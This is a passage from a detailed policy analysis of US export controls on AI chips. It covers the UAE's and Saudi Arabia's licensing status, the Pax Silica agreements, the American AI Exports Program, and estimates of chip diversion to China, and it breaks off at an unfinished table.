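The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. Before January 2025, BIS applied that rule to foreign-made chips only if they were going to certain countries in the D groups or to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country. Now a chip that meets the rule's tests is subject to the EAR wherever it goes, so the new license requirement for Malaysia and Singapore, which are not in group D, applies to servers shipped from Taiwan.

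BIS also kept the idea behind universal status, trusting a company because of where it is based, when it exempted US-headquartered companies in the five newly controlled countries. The exemption is simpler than universal status and in some ways easier to get, since the company does not have to pass a security review or keep a set share of its chips at home. It is also narrower, because a Japanese or French cloud company could have applied for universal status but does not qualify for the exemption.

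Local operators in those five countries fared worst. The 2024 program was open to data centers in any country outside D:5 where covered chips needed a license. On November 19, 2026, Malaysia met that description for the first time since BIS created the program, but BIS abolished the program the same day. Even an operator in Johor with excellent security and a government ready to vouch for it cannot apply for standing approval as a data center. Its suppliers must seek licenses unless BIS exempts the company by name.

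## Trust by name: the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates is the only country for which BIS publishes a list of buyers that may receive covered chips without a license. BIS created the list in July 2026, after US officials had bargained for two years with an Emirati company and the Emirati government, often over the same promises. Saudi Arabia started later and has an ordinary license for its national AI company, Humain, but no list.

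The Emirati company is G42, which runs data centers and a cloud business and has projects in spacecraft and genomics. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president, so a promise from G42 is nearly a state commitment.

### Microsoft's investment in G42

In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 had cleared the way for the investment by promising to divest from the Chinese technology company Huawei, according to *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit. Around the same time, G42 told US lawmakers that it would stop buying Chinese equipment and sell its stakes in Chinese companies.

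The deal let Washington rely on a US company's legal obligations as well as an Emirati promise. Microsoft is subject to US courts and needs US export licenses of its own, and a board seat gave it insight into G42's business. The two companies also announced a binding security agreement, backed by assurances to both governments.

G42's promises covered only G42. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, points out in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) that Emirati state funds such as Mubadala still invest in China. By dealing with one company instead of judging the whole country, BIS could leave open whether those investments mattered.

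### The May 2025 framework

When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments agreed to cooperate on AI and announced the UAE-US AI Campus, a site for up to 5 gigawatts of data centers. Reuters reported at the time that a draft of the deal would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for US companies operating there.

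If the 500,000 chips were B200s, at 36,000 TPP each, a year's imports would total 18 billion TPP. The abandoned country cap was 790 million TPP for three years, although approved companies could have exceeded it. BIS never put the 500,000 figure into a regulation, and the UAE Rule cites the framework without giving a number.

In return, the Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in the American data centers of Stargate, a venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). The White House also announced a commitment by the Emirates to build or finance US data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, repeated the promise in The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025):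 "What we build in the UAE, we will continue to match in the US."

Nobody has published a tally of the US data center capacity that the UAE has built or funded to match its capacity at home. Core42, G42's cloud company, is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis, according to EnterpriseAM. Together, the two sites' 80 megawatts would match 40 percent of the first 200 megawatts due in Abu Dhabi. The total may be much higher if the governments also count money that Emirati funds put into other companies' data centers.

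Matching investment addresses Washington's worry that the largest AI data centers would move abroad, and it brings money into the United States. It does nothing to keep chips in Abu Dhabi out of Chinese hands. The Emirates had already pledged to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls the approach "Compute Diplomacy."

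Aryam Investment 1, an Abu Dhabi company, bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, for $500 million. Democratic lawmakers have questioned whether the purchase influenced chip approvals. No link has been proven, but the lawmakers promised to investigate if they won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and Democrats won those elections.

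### Licenses for American operators, then for G42

BIS approved chips for American companies in the Emirates before it approved any for G42 under the framework. Microsoft and Oracle received licenses for projects there in 2025. Smith said Microsoft had to meet "very strict conditions."

He also published chip numbers, which few buyers do. In a November 2025 blog post, he wrote that Microsoft had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the Emirates, and that new licenses allowed the equivalent of 60,400 more in GB300s. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992. If Microsoft measured equivalence by TPP, the new licenses covered only about 5,600 GB300s, and all its chips in the Emirates together would have used about half of the old country cap.

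On November 19, 2025, six months after the framework, the Commerce Department announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that G42 and Humain could each buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)," provided they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements." The department did not publish the requirements. Bloomberg's sources said the agreements with the two governments included terms against diversion but declined to describe the conditions on the chips. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the requirements with the detailed demands of the 2024 data center program.

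### How much computing power 35,000 GB300s provide

The Commerce Department gave no TPP figure, and "GB300" is ambiguous. Nvidia uses the name for a module with one CPU and two B300 GPUs, but buyers often use it for a single GPU in that module. Because the department wrote "chips," one GB300 most naturally counts as one GPU, with a TPP of about 54,000. Counting each GB300 as a two-GPU module would double the total.

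| | One GB300 = one GPU | One GB300 = two GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aggregate TPP | 1,890,000,000 | 3,780,000,000 |
| In H100s | About 119,000 | About 239,000 |
| Compared with the country cap (790,000,000) | 2.4 times | 4.8 times |
| Compared with the cap after a security agreement (1,580,000,000) | 1.2 times | 2.4 times |

If each GB300 counts as one GPU, G42 alone received approval for more than twice what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed all ordinary buyers in the Emirates over three years. This comparison somewhat exaggerates how much more generous the Trump administration was than its predecessor, because under the abandoned rule G42 could have applied for national validated end user status, which had a ceiling of about 320,000 H100s per country. G42's 35,000 GB300s would have used 37 percent of that.

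The approval is also small next to the plans for Abu Dhabi. At 72 GPUs per rack, 35,000 GPUs fill 486 racks, which draw about 60 megawatts before cooling. The first 200 megawatts of the campus could power roughly 1,600 racks, or 115,000 GPUs, and somewhat fewer after accounting for cooling. G42's approval could not have filled even that first stage, so its American partners would have had to bring chips under their own licenses.

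### What the move to group A:5 changed

BIS removed most of these limits with the UAE Rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, which took effect on July 10, 2026, and was published in the Federal Register four days later. The rule moved the country from groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons concerns) and D:4 (missile concerns) to A:5.

Much of the rule covers exports unrelated to AI. An exporter can now use a license exception to send a drone to a trade show in the Emirates even if BIS controls the drone as missile technology. The D:4 listing had prevented this. Approved buyers can also use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) for certain satellites, military items, and equipment for oil production or civil nuclear power.

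BIS kept the license requirement for covered chips going to the Emirates even though the country was listed in A:5. For the less powerful 3A090.b chips, it added the country by name to the regulation. For the strongest chips, it relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, which it was not enforcing for any other A:5 country, until the Remote Access Rule set a separate requirement for the Emirates.

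BIS gave the US alliance with the UAE as its main reason for the upgrade. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the US war against Iran that began in February 2026. The rule's preamble also mentions Emirati investment in the United States and a BIS export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to monitor trade. BIS did not compare Emirati controls with those of other countries, so Saudi Arabia and Malaysia cannot tell from the rule what standard they would have to meet.

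### Who is on the list

The three-part list is in supplement no. 8 to part 740 of the EAR. BIS treats MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, separately.

| Buyer in the Emirates | Covered chips without a license? | STA? | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
| G42, including G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 | Yes | No | Expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
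| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Yes | Yes | None specific to the list |
| MGX | No, but BIS "intends to favorably review" its applications | No | The promise appears only in the preamble |
| Everyone else | No | No | Can apply to join the list |

The rule sets no limit on quantity, so a listed buyer can buy far more than 35,000 GB300s, but the final recipient and every end user must also be on the list. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises exporters to check that each of them is listed and that the listing covers the permission they want to use.

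The rule makes it easier for the Emirati government to place its computing with G42 or an American company than with any other Emirati firm. A ministry can receive 500 B300s in its own data center without a license. If it hires a state-owned telecom company to receive and run them, the supplier needs a license, because the telecom company is not on the list. The supplier needs no license if the ministry hires G42's Core42 or Microsoft instead.

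The American entries are broader than the Emirati ones. Approval of the eight US companies covers all their subsidiaries, but a G42 subsidiary that BIS did not name needs its own approval. The US companies, unlike G42, can also use STA to import security equipment for their data centers, such as thermal cameras. A US cloud provider outside the eight, such as CoreWeave, still needs a license for the Emirates, although its supplier could send the same servers to Malaysia without one.

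It is less clear how the requirement for every end user applies to a cloud company. If an Emirati bank that rents GPUs from Core42 counted as an end user, Core42 could use its license-free chips only for the government and other listed companies, which would ruin its business. BIS has traditionally held that a cloud customer receives no item, which suggests that the bank is not an end user. But BIS now treats a Chinese company that remotely uses most of a data center as a party the chips are "for," which weakens that view. A bank that wants exclusive use of a whole block of Core42's chips should probably ask BIS first.

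Listing may also have weakened US control over G42. The November 2025 approval came with security and reporting conditions, but those should have lapsed when G42 stopped needing a license. New shipments carry no such conditions, and the UAE Rule itself sets no security standard or reporting duty for chip buyers. G42 may have made the same promises in the bilateral agreements, whose terms are not public. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, says the upgrade to the UAE's export status will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

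Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* reports that no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel and Saudi Arabia, has the Emirates' status. That is true of the package as a whole, but the average Israeli buyer, who needs no license, can get chips more easily than the average Emirati buyer.

### Becoming a US company

In the preamble, BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 will have to apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, which is 270 days after the rule took effect. BIS did not define "become U.S. companies." Export control specialists told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such a condition and did not know whether to take it seriously.

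Incorporating in Delaware would be the cheapest way for G42 to comply. Selling a majority stake to an American company would be the most drastic, and Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about doing so. G42 could also place its most sensitive business under a separate American board. BIS might apply the test in the Remote Access Rule, whose exemption for American buyers depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Under that test, a Delaware registration would not be enough. G42 told EnterpriseAM only that it already has substantial ties to the United States and will comply with all requirements.

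The supplement itself does not include the condition. A note there provides that the two companies' authorization "shall automatically expire" on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice, with no exception for a company that has become American. Covington reads the two passages together to mean that becoming a US company would prevent the expiry, which is surely what BIS meant. Even so, G42 would be unwise to restructure without first getting written notice from BIS.

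If the authorization expires, G42 should be able to keep the chips it has already received lawfully, but its suppliers would need licenses for new ones. That would hurt a company that wants to expand and buy each new generation of chips.

Park expects Abu Dhabi to seek renewal rather than restructure, which the rule allows because the companies can apply to keep their status. EnterpriseAM suggests that Washington may want a checkpoint in case problems arise, a bargaining chip in wider economic talks, or an ownership stake like the one it took in Intel. The deadline serves the first two aims whether or not G42 ever becomes American. An ownership stake would make G42 much less appealing to governments that want computing outside US control.

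The UAE also has some leverage. Microsoft and the US private equity firm Silver Lake own parts of G42 and would lose money if G42's chip supply stopped. Emirati investors have also put money into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

### How other companies apply

Any other company in the Emirates can request a listing by asking BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to tell the company and, if the answer is yes, starts the process of adding it to the list. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which may review ordinary license applications, have no stated role.

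For STA, BIS weighs US security and foreign policy interests and the applicant's compliance record case by case. It gives no separate criteria for chips. An Emirati data center company can therefore find out how to apply but not what level of security would be enough.

G42 and Core42 would use the same procedure to renew. If BIS received their requests by March 2, 2027, and everyone met the deadlines, they would have an answer by April 6. Given how long BIS takes to process licenses, they would be wise to apply much earlier.

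BIS expects the whole UAE Rule to reduce license applications by only about 50 a year. Ordinary companies in the Emirates still need licenses for chips. There are few listed buyers, but they place very large orders.

### Rules that still bind listed companies

Buyers on the list are exempt from the destination test but not from part 744 of the EAR, which includes the headquarters rule, the Entity List and limits on certain uses.

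Covington highlights a May 2025 BIS policy on training AI models for companies based in China or another D:5 country. Suppliers need a license if they know that such a model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The policy sets no minimum amount of computing power, so it could apply to as few as ten GPUs.

The Remote Access Rule's limit on renting also applies to listed companies. If Core42 gave the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese internet company access to 300 B300s, or 16,200,000 TPP, it would exceed the threshold and normally need a license. So would OpenAI or Microsoft with such a client in Abu Dhabi.

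### Saudi Arabia's license

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched Humain in May 2025. That October, Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said he had given US officials detailed guarantees, including that Humain would not buy Huawei equipment, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). Three weeks later, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington, Humain received the same approval as G42, for the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, with the same unpublished security and reporting requirements.

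Amin's pledge covers what Humain buys, but it doesn't remove Huawei from Saudi Arabia, where its cloud business has operated since September 2023. G42 went further by also promising to sell its stakes in Chinese companies.

The two approvals were equal in size, but the Emirates has since moved ahead. Saudi buyers still need a license for every order that an existing one does not cover. BIS presumes approval but can revoke a license without notice, and Park says Humain's may be "ephemeral."

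The difference also applies to American companies. Amazon and xAI need no license for chips in the Emirates, but their suppliers need one to ship chips to Saudi Arabia. According to Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025), Amazon's cloud division is to install up to 150,000 Nvidia GPUs in Riyadh, and xAI is to use a Saudi site of more than 500 megawatts. Humain plans to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs over three years, about 17 times what the approval allows. Some of them will go to data centers in the United States, where Humain needs no export license.

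Humain's latest plan also seems to exceed the approval. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) describes about 6,000 B300s from late 2026 and 21,000 GPUs from Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, in 2027. The B300s would use 324 million of the approved 1.89 billion TPP. The rest would cover the Rubin GPUs only if each had a TPP below about 74,600, or 1.4 times that of a B300. Nvidia advertises Rubin as much faster than that. If all these chips are for Saudi Arabia, Humain needs a further license or has one that nobody has announced.

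Park offers several reasons for the gap between the two countries. The Emirates has been a Major Defense Partner since September 2024, while Saudi Arabia has the lesser title of Major Non-NATO Ally. BIS has its export control officer in the Emirates, and Park suggests that Emirati compliance may look more "legible" to Washington. The Emirati framework was six months older, though she gives that less weight.

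Major Defense Partner status best explains why the two countries are treated differently. India is the only country besides the UAE with that title, and BIS moved it to Country Group A:5 in 2018, two years after Washington granted the title. The UAE waited almost as long for the same move. Ties to China explain less, because members of Congress have raised concerns about them for both Gulf countries.

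### What has arrived and what is running

Announcements about AI compute in the Gulf mix plans, approvals and working machines. As of early December 2026, much less is on record for each of these separately.

| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planned | 5 gigawatts of data centers, starting with the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE | Up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs for Humain, some of them in the United States |
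| Approved by Washington for the national company | 35,000 GB300s for G42 in 2025; no limit since July 2026 | 35,000 GB300s for Humain |
| Arrived | A "first batch" by May 2026, size unknown | A first shipment in December 2025, size unknown |
| Confirmed as running | Microsoft's chips; no confirmation for Stargate UAE | Humain's Nvidia and AMD systems, sizes unknown |

Stargate UAE is a $30 billion project that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In May 2026, the Emirati ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said its first 200 megawatts would start "very soon" and confirmed the first delivery of chips to the country, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). In June, officials spoke of 500 megawatts by the end of the year, according to Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026),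 but by September the figure was 200 again. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) found in late October that the first phase's progress was unclear and that later phases existed only as plans.

Iranian strikes in March damaged two of Amazon's data centers in the Emirates, and an Iranian military video in April named Stargate UAE as a possible target. License-free access to chips does not reduce this risk. Reuters's sources said that officials now expect to spread the later phases of the campus across the country and may put some of them underground. G42 said that work was progressing as planned.

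Humain has reported more progress, although the figures are its own. It opened a cloud service on Nvidia B300 systems around the start of September 2026, with the Saudi Ministry of Commerce among the first customers, and reported that customers were already using more than 90 percent of the capacity, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud*. That usage is evidence of demand but not much evidence of scale, because a small cluster fills up quickly. Humain expects the service to reach about 35 megawatts by mid-2027, enough for about 20,000 B300s at the rate used above, before allowing for cooling.

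AMD's MI355X accelerators are also in production use at Humain, Combs (2026) reported in August in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* adds that Adobe is moving some of its AI work to Qualcomm accelerators there. Humain has publicly put its new chips to work even though its legal position is weaker than G42's. G42 has needed no license since July but has not yet announced that the first part of Stargate UAE is running.

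## Trust by agreement: export programs, supply-chain pacts and trade deals

The Gulf states got chips under their deals because the Commerce Department followed up with licenses and, for the Emirates, a change to the regulations. Many other governments have signed AI partnership agreements with Washington since 2025. Signing one does not by itself change whether a supplier needs a license, because BIS sets that requirement in the EAR. So for each agreement it helps to ask what the partner promised, what it got, and whether BIS then changed anything.

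### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a State Department initiative to make AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers, less dependent on China. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in Washington on December 12, 2025: the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February. The European Commission signed for the EU in June, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories by August. It also counts 35 countries behind a separate AI Opportunity Statement on expanding access to AI.

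*The Pax Silica Declaration* (2025), the founding text as published by Australia's Department of Industry, is about a page long. The closest it comes to promising chips is a statement that the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. It does not define a trusted partner or mention licenses. The signatories also recognize the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technology, a phrase that leaves each government in control of its own export rules.

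Pax Silica members have received some practical benefits, but none replaces an export license. When the Emirates joined, its minister of state, Saeed Al Hajeri, said the country would be able to fast-track investments through the US committee that screens foreign buyers, according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026). This would speed up Emirati investment in the United States but not chip exports to the Emirates. Signatories will also get "concierge" help with buying US AI products, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*.

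In June, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state in charge of Pax Silica, announced Pax Pass, which would give members faster, pre-approved cargo processing for valuable AI goods shipped through Panama (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). A supplier that needs an export license for a rack of GPUs would still have to get it before shipping.

Ten countries went further on November 15, 2026, by signing the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. It defines the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure the signatories want to protect, calls protecting them "a shared endeavor," and provides for working groups. It has no clause on licensing either. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later, according to a Financial Times report cited in NDTV's *Amid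 Nvidia Row, India Joins US Push To Secure AI Supply Chains*.

### Nine partners with the same text and different access

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS filed the Remote Access Rule for publication on November 16, one day after the San Francisco signing. The table shows the status of each of the nine foreign signatories since the rule took effect on November 19. The entries apply to local companies with no Chinese parent.

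| Signatory | Joined Pax Silica | License needed for covered chips? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom | December 2025 | No |
| India | February 2026 | No |
| United Arab Emirates | January 2026 | Yes, unless the company is on the approved list |
| Qatar | January 2026 | Yes, with a presumption of approval |
| Singapore | December 2025 | Yes, with case-by-case review |

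Singapore is the clearest test of whether membership secures access. It was a founding member and signed the second declaration, but four days after that signing, its companies lost the license-free access they had when the country joined.

The State Department's and BIS's positions may be compatible. BIS cited the risk of diversion, which depends on the companies that buy and resell chips in Singapore as well as on the government's intentions. A license requirement lets BIS review each buyer. Membership may also help a little in that review, because BIS considers how well a government coordinates with it on enforcement. Singapore could point to the new working groups, but neither declaration requires BIS to give them any weight.

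The Emirates joined Pax Silica in January and moved to group A:5 in July, but Pax Silica was probably not the reason for the move. Qatar signed two days before the Emirates and is still in D:4, and BIS justified the Emirati upgrade mainly by citing the military alliance.

### Chip clauses in trade agreements

Trade agreements tend to contain more specific promises. In an August 2025 joint statement with the United States, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of US AI chips and planned to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones. The United States said it would try to facilitate the exports once those requirements were in place.

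That offer was modest because BIS had stopped enforcing the worldwide license requirement three months earlier. A German or Polish company could already buy the chips without a license, and still can. The EU's intention to buy doesn't oblige any European company to place an order.

Britain's Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum of September 2025, is mostly about joint research and promoting each other's AI industries. Washington suspended it that December in a wider trade dispute. British buyers needed no license before the deal, and neither the deal nor its suspension changed that.

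Malaysia promised the most on export controls. In its October 2025 trade agreement with the United States, it agreed to align with US controls and keep its companies from undermining them. Mintz's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach To AI Leadership* (2025) reports that President Trump announced the agreement at a summit of Southeast Asian countries, along with frameworks for Thailand, Vietnam and Cambodia. The law firm noted that many of the arrangements announced around then were non-binding, with enforceable commitments still to come.

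Thirteen months later BIS put Malaysia and Thailand on its list of five countries that need licenses, and Vietnam had needed them all along. For BIS, a promise to police exports matters only to the extent that the country enforces it. A Malaysian negotiator could fairly object that Malaysia accepted US export policy and then got worse access than countries that had promised nothing.

### The American AI Exports Program

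The American AI Exports Program is the only one of these instruments that offers help with licenses. President Trump ordered it in Executive Order 14320 in July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it in October. Commerce now calls it the American SI Exports Program, using the administration's new term for AI. US companies form consortia that each sell a complete package of AI technology, and American diplomats offer foreign buyers a choice of the approved packages.

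#### How Commerce chose the consortia

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires a package to cover five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security, and applications. The agency promotes US exports and is separate from BIS, though both belong to the Commerce Department. The consortium's lead company must be American and have no foreign parent. No member, subcontractor or local partner may be based in a "country of concern" or controlled from one.

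The models must be majority-owned by Americans, except for open-weight models (which anyone can download) that a US-owned company deploys and supports. A consortium could offer a model from the French developer Mistral this way, but not one from China's Alibaba.

For hardware, Commerce presumes that a package has enough US content if American manufacturing accounts for at least 51 percent of the value. That threshold could be hard to meet with GPUs that TSMC makes in Taiwan, which may be why a package below 51 percent can still qualify. Commerce uses no fixed scoring formula and approves any eligible proposal that it finds to be in the national interest.

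Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce announced the first 33 consortia on November 16, the day BIS filed the Remote Access Rule. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026).

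The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported that Commerce would name more than two dozen US companies, including Nvidia and OpenAI, as "national champions" (summarized in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*). The call for proposals uses a similar term, "National Champion Enterprises," for foreign companies. In exceptional cases, Commerce may let a foreign company supply most of the hardware layer or the models, but only in a package for its own country. This partly addresses the Atlantic Council's complaint that non-US companies seemed to be shut out.

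#### What designation does for a license

The program requires nothing of the foreign government, because the sellers apply. A buyer gets a ready-made offer, support from US officials and possibly US financing. Mondaq's *U.S. Launches "American AI Exports Program"* lists loans, guarantees and political risk insurance among the forms of financing. Financing could matter more than licensing in a country like Kenya, where a local company can already import covered chips without a license but may struggle to pay for them.

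The program's website promises consortia "prioritized processing" of license applications at BIS (Commerce Department, *AI Consortia*). But the call for proposals offers priority consideration only as far as law and agency procedure permit, and it says that designation does not guarantee a license. A designated consortium may therefore get an answer sooner, but BIS applies the same review policy to it as to other applicants.

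Even the gain in speed is uncertain. A prioritized application could still wait on Under Secretary Kessler's desk, and a short-staffed BIS may have to slow down other applications to speed these up.

Suppose a Malaysian ministry chooses a package from Microsoft's consortium. If Microsoft installs the GPUs in its own Malaysian data center and sells the ministry a service, its supplier needs no license, because Microsoft is headquartered in the United States. If the ministry wants to own the GPUs, the supplier has to apply for one. The designation changes neither result, though it might shorten the wait for a license. The quickest way to use an American package in Malaysia is therefore to have an American company own the hardware.

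Licensing help matters little to some of the consortia. Salesforce's package runs on its own cloud architecture, so a typical customer would receive software services and no chips. The company says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). This fits the warning in *It’s Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) that the program should not become a way of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway.

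A second track, which opened for applications on November 30, looks more useful for chip buyers. It lets companies form a consortium for a single deal, covering only the layers that deal needs. A server maker and a network supplier could apply together for one data center in Singapore, but they would still need the license.

### The draft rule that tied chips to investment

In March 2026, BIS withdrew its planned replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule before publishing it. According to reporters who saw or heard about a draft, the replacement would have made government agreements part of the licensing process.

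The draft rule would have required US permission for virtually all exports of AI accelerators, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). Buyers in France and Japan would have needed licenses again. Approval would have depended partly on agreements between governments and on how much computing power each end user wanted, according to Eastland's *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* (2026).

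Larger orders faced stricter conditions. CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* gives the two larger order sizes, and Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* gives the smallest. The last column converts each size into H100 equivalents by TPP, assuming every chip is a GB300 with one GPU.

| Order | Reported condition | Equivalent in H100s |
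| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 1,000 | Faster approval | About 3,400 |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government | About 341,000 |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in US data centers, or security guarantees | About 682,000 |

Tom's Hardware reports that medium-sized buyers would have needed clearance from the Commerce Department before they could apply, and would have had to disclose their business activities and accept on-site inspections.

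These limits were looser than the AI Diffusion Rule's. The smallest band was twice the earlier small-order allowance, and the largest began at more than double the ceiling for a nationally approved company. The G42 and Humain approvals, at 35,000 chips each, would have required government assurances but no investment. Only a few projects worldwide would have reached the top band.

Commerce said on March 5 that officials were discussing how to formalize the approach it had taken with Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, both of which had agreed to invest in the United States. If other buyers had to match every dollar they spent at home with one spent in America, they would need to raise twice the capital, which a Gulf sovereign wealth fund can do far more easily than a Polish cloud company. Tom's Hardware calculated that such a rule would double buyers' costs, but that overstates the burden, since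 the buyer would own part of an American data center that could earn money.

After the withdrawal, a US official told Reuters that the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft." A former official thought the reversal probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to promote American AI while protecting national security. In August, Tom's Hardware reported in *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* that a scaled-down replacement was coming, and BIS issued the Remote Access Rule in November.

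BIS requires licenses in far fewer places under that rule than it would have under the draft. It does not list investment in the United States as a factor in reviewing applications for the five newly controlled countries. A government can still offer to invest, as the Emirates did, but no regulation sets how many chips it would receive in return.

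## Diversion: how a country or company loses trust

When BIS added five countries to its license list in November 2026, it cited the risk of diversion, meaning the movement of controlled chips to recipients or uses that BIS has not authorized. Four days after the requirement took effect, BIS blacklisted the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed for the same reason. Neither step required a criminal conviction, so a country or company can lose easy access because US officials think its chips might end up in China.

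### What counts as diversion

Moving chips across a border is diversion if the move needs a license and doesn't have one. A Thai company that buys servers with H100s and ships them to Shenzhen without a license breaks US export rules, even if it bought the servers lawfully. A French company that sells its old H100s to a German one needs no license, so the sale is ordinary resale. A sale between two Malaysian companies was also ordinary resale until November 19, 2026.

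GPUs also pass through Southeast Asia as parts for server factories. Super Micro, a US server maker, can build up to 5,000 server racks a month at a plant in Johor, according to TrendForce (2025), and Taiwan's Wiwynn also assembles servers there. A shipment of GPUs leaving Johor may therefore be lawful.

Remote access differs from smuggling because the chips stay where they are, but it can still be unauthorized. Fortune (2025) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, built AI models on Nvidia chips in data centers there, and planned to take the models home. Under the Remote Access Rule, the operator in a similar case could now be in breach if it supplied enough computing power without a license.

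### How many chips reached China

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. It puts the total at 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power, and about thirteen times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed an ordinary middle-tier country over three years.

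Epoch reached its estimate by two routes. First it added up the publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. It reduced that total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment matters far more. Suppose the known cases put 150,000 H100 equivalents into China. If journalists and investigators catch 80 percent of smuggling, the true total is under 190,000, but if they catch 10 percent, it is 1.5 million. Epoch's middle value of 25 percent is a reasonable guess, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

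The other way to estimate diversion starts inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal and sellers advertise. Epoch multiplied an estimated number of sellers by an estimated volume per seller. It followed the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), which had found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The stock those sellers claimed implied about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

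The first route gave about 530,000 H100 equivalents and the second about 700,000. Epoch also compared its results with those of CNAS for 2024 and of the newsletter ChinaTalk for 2025 and for the two years together:

| Period | Earlier estimate, in H100 equivalents | Epoch's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
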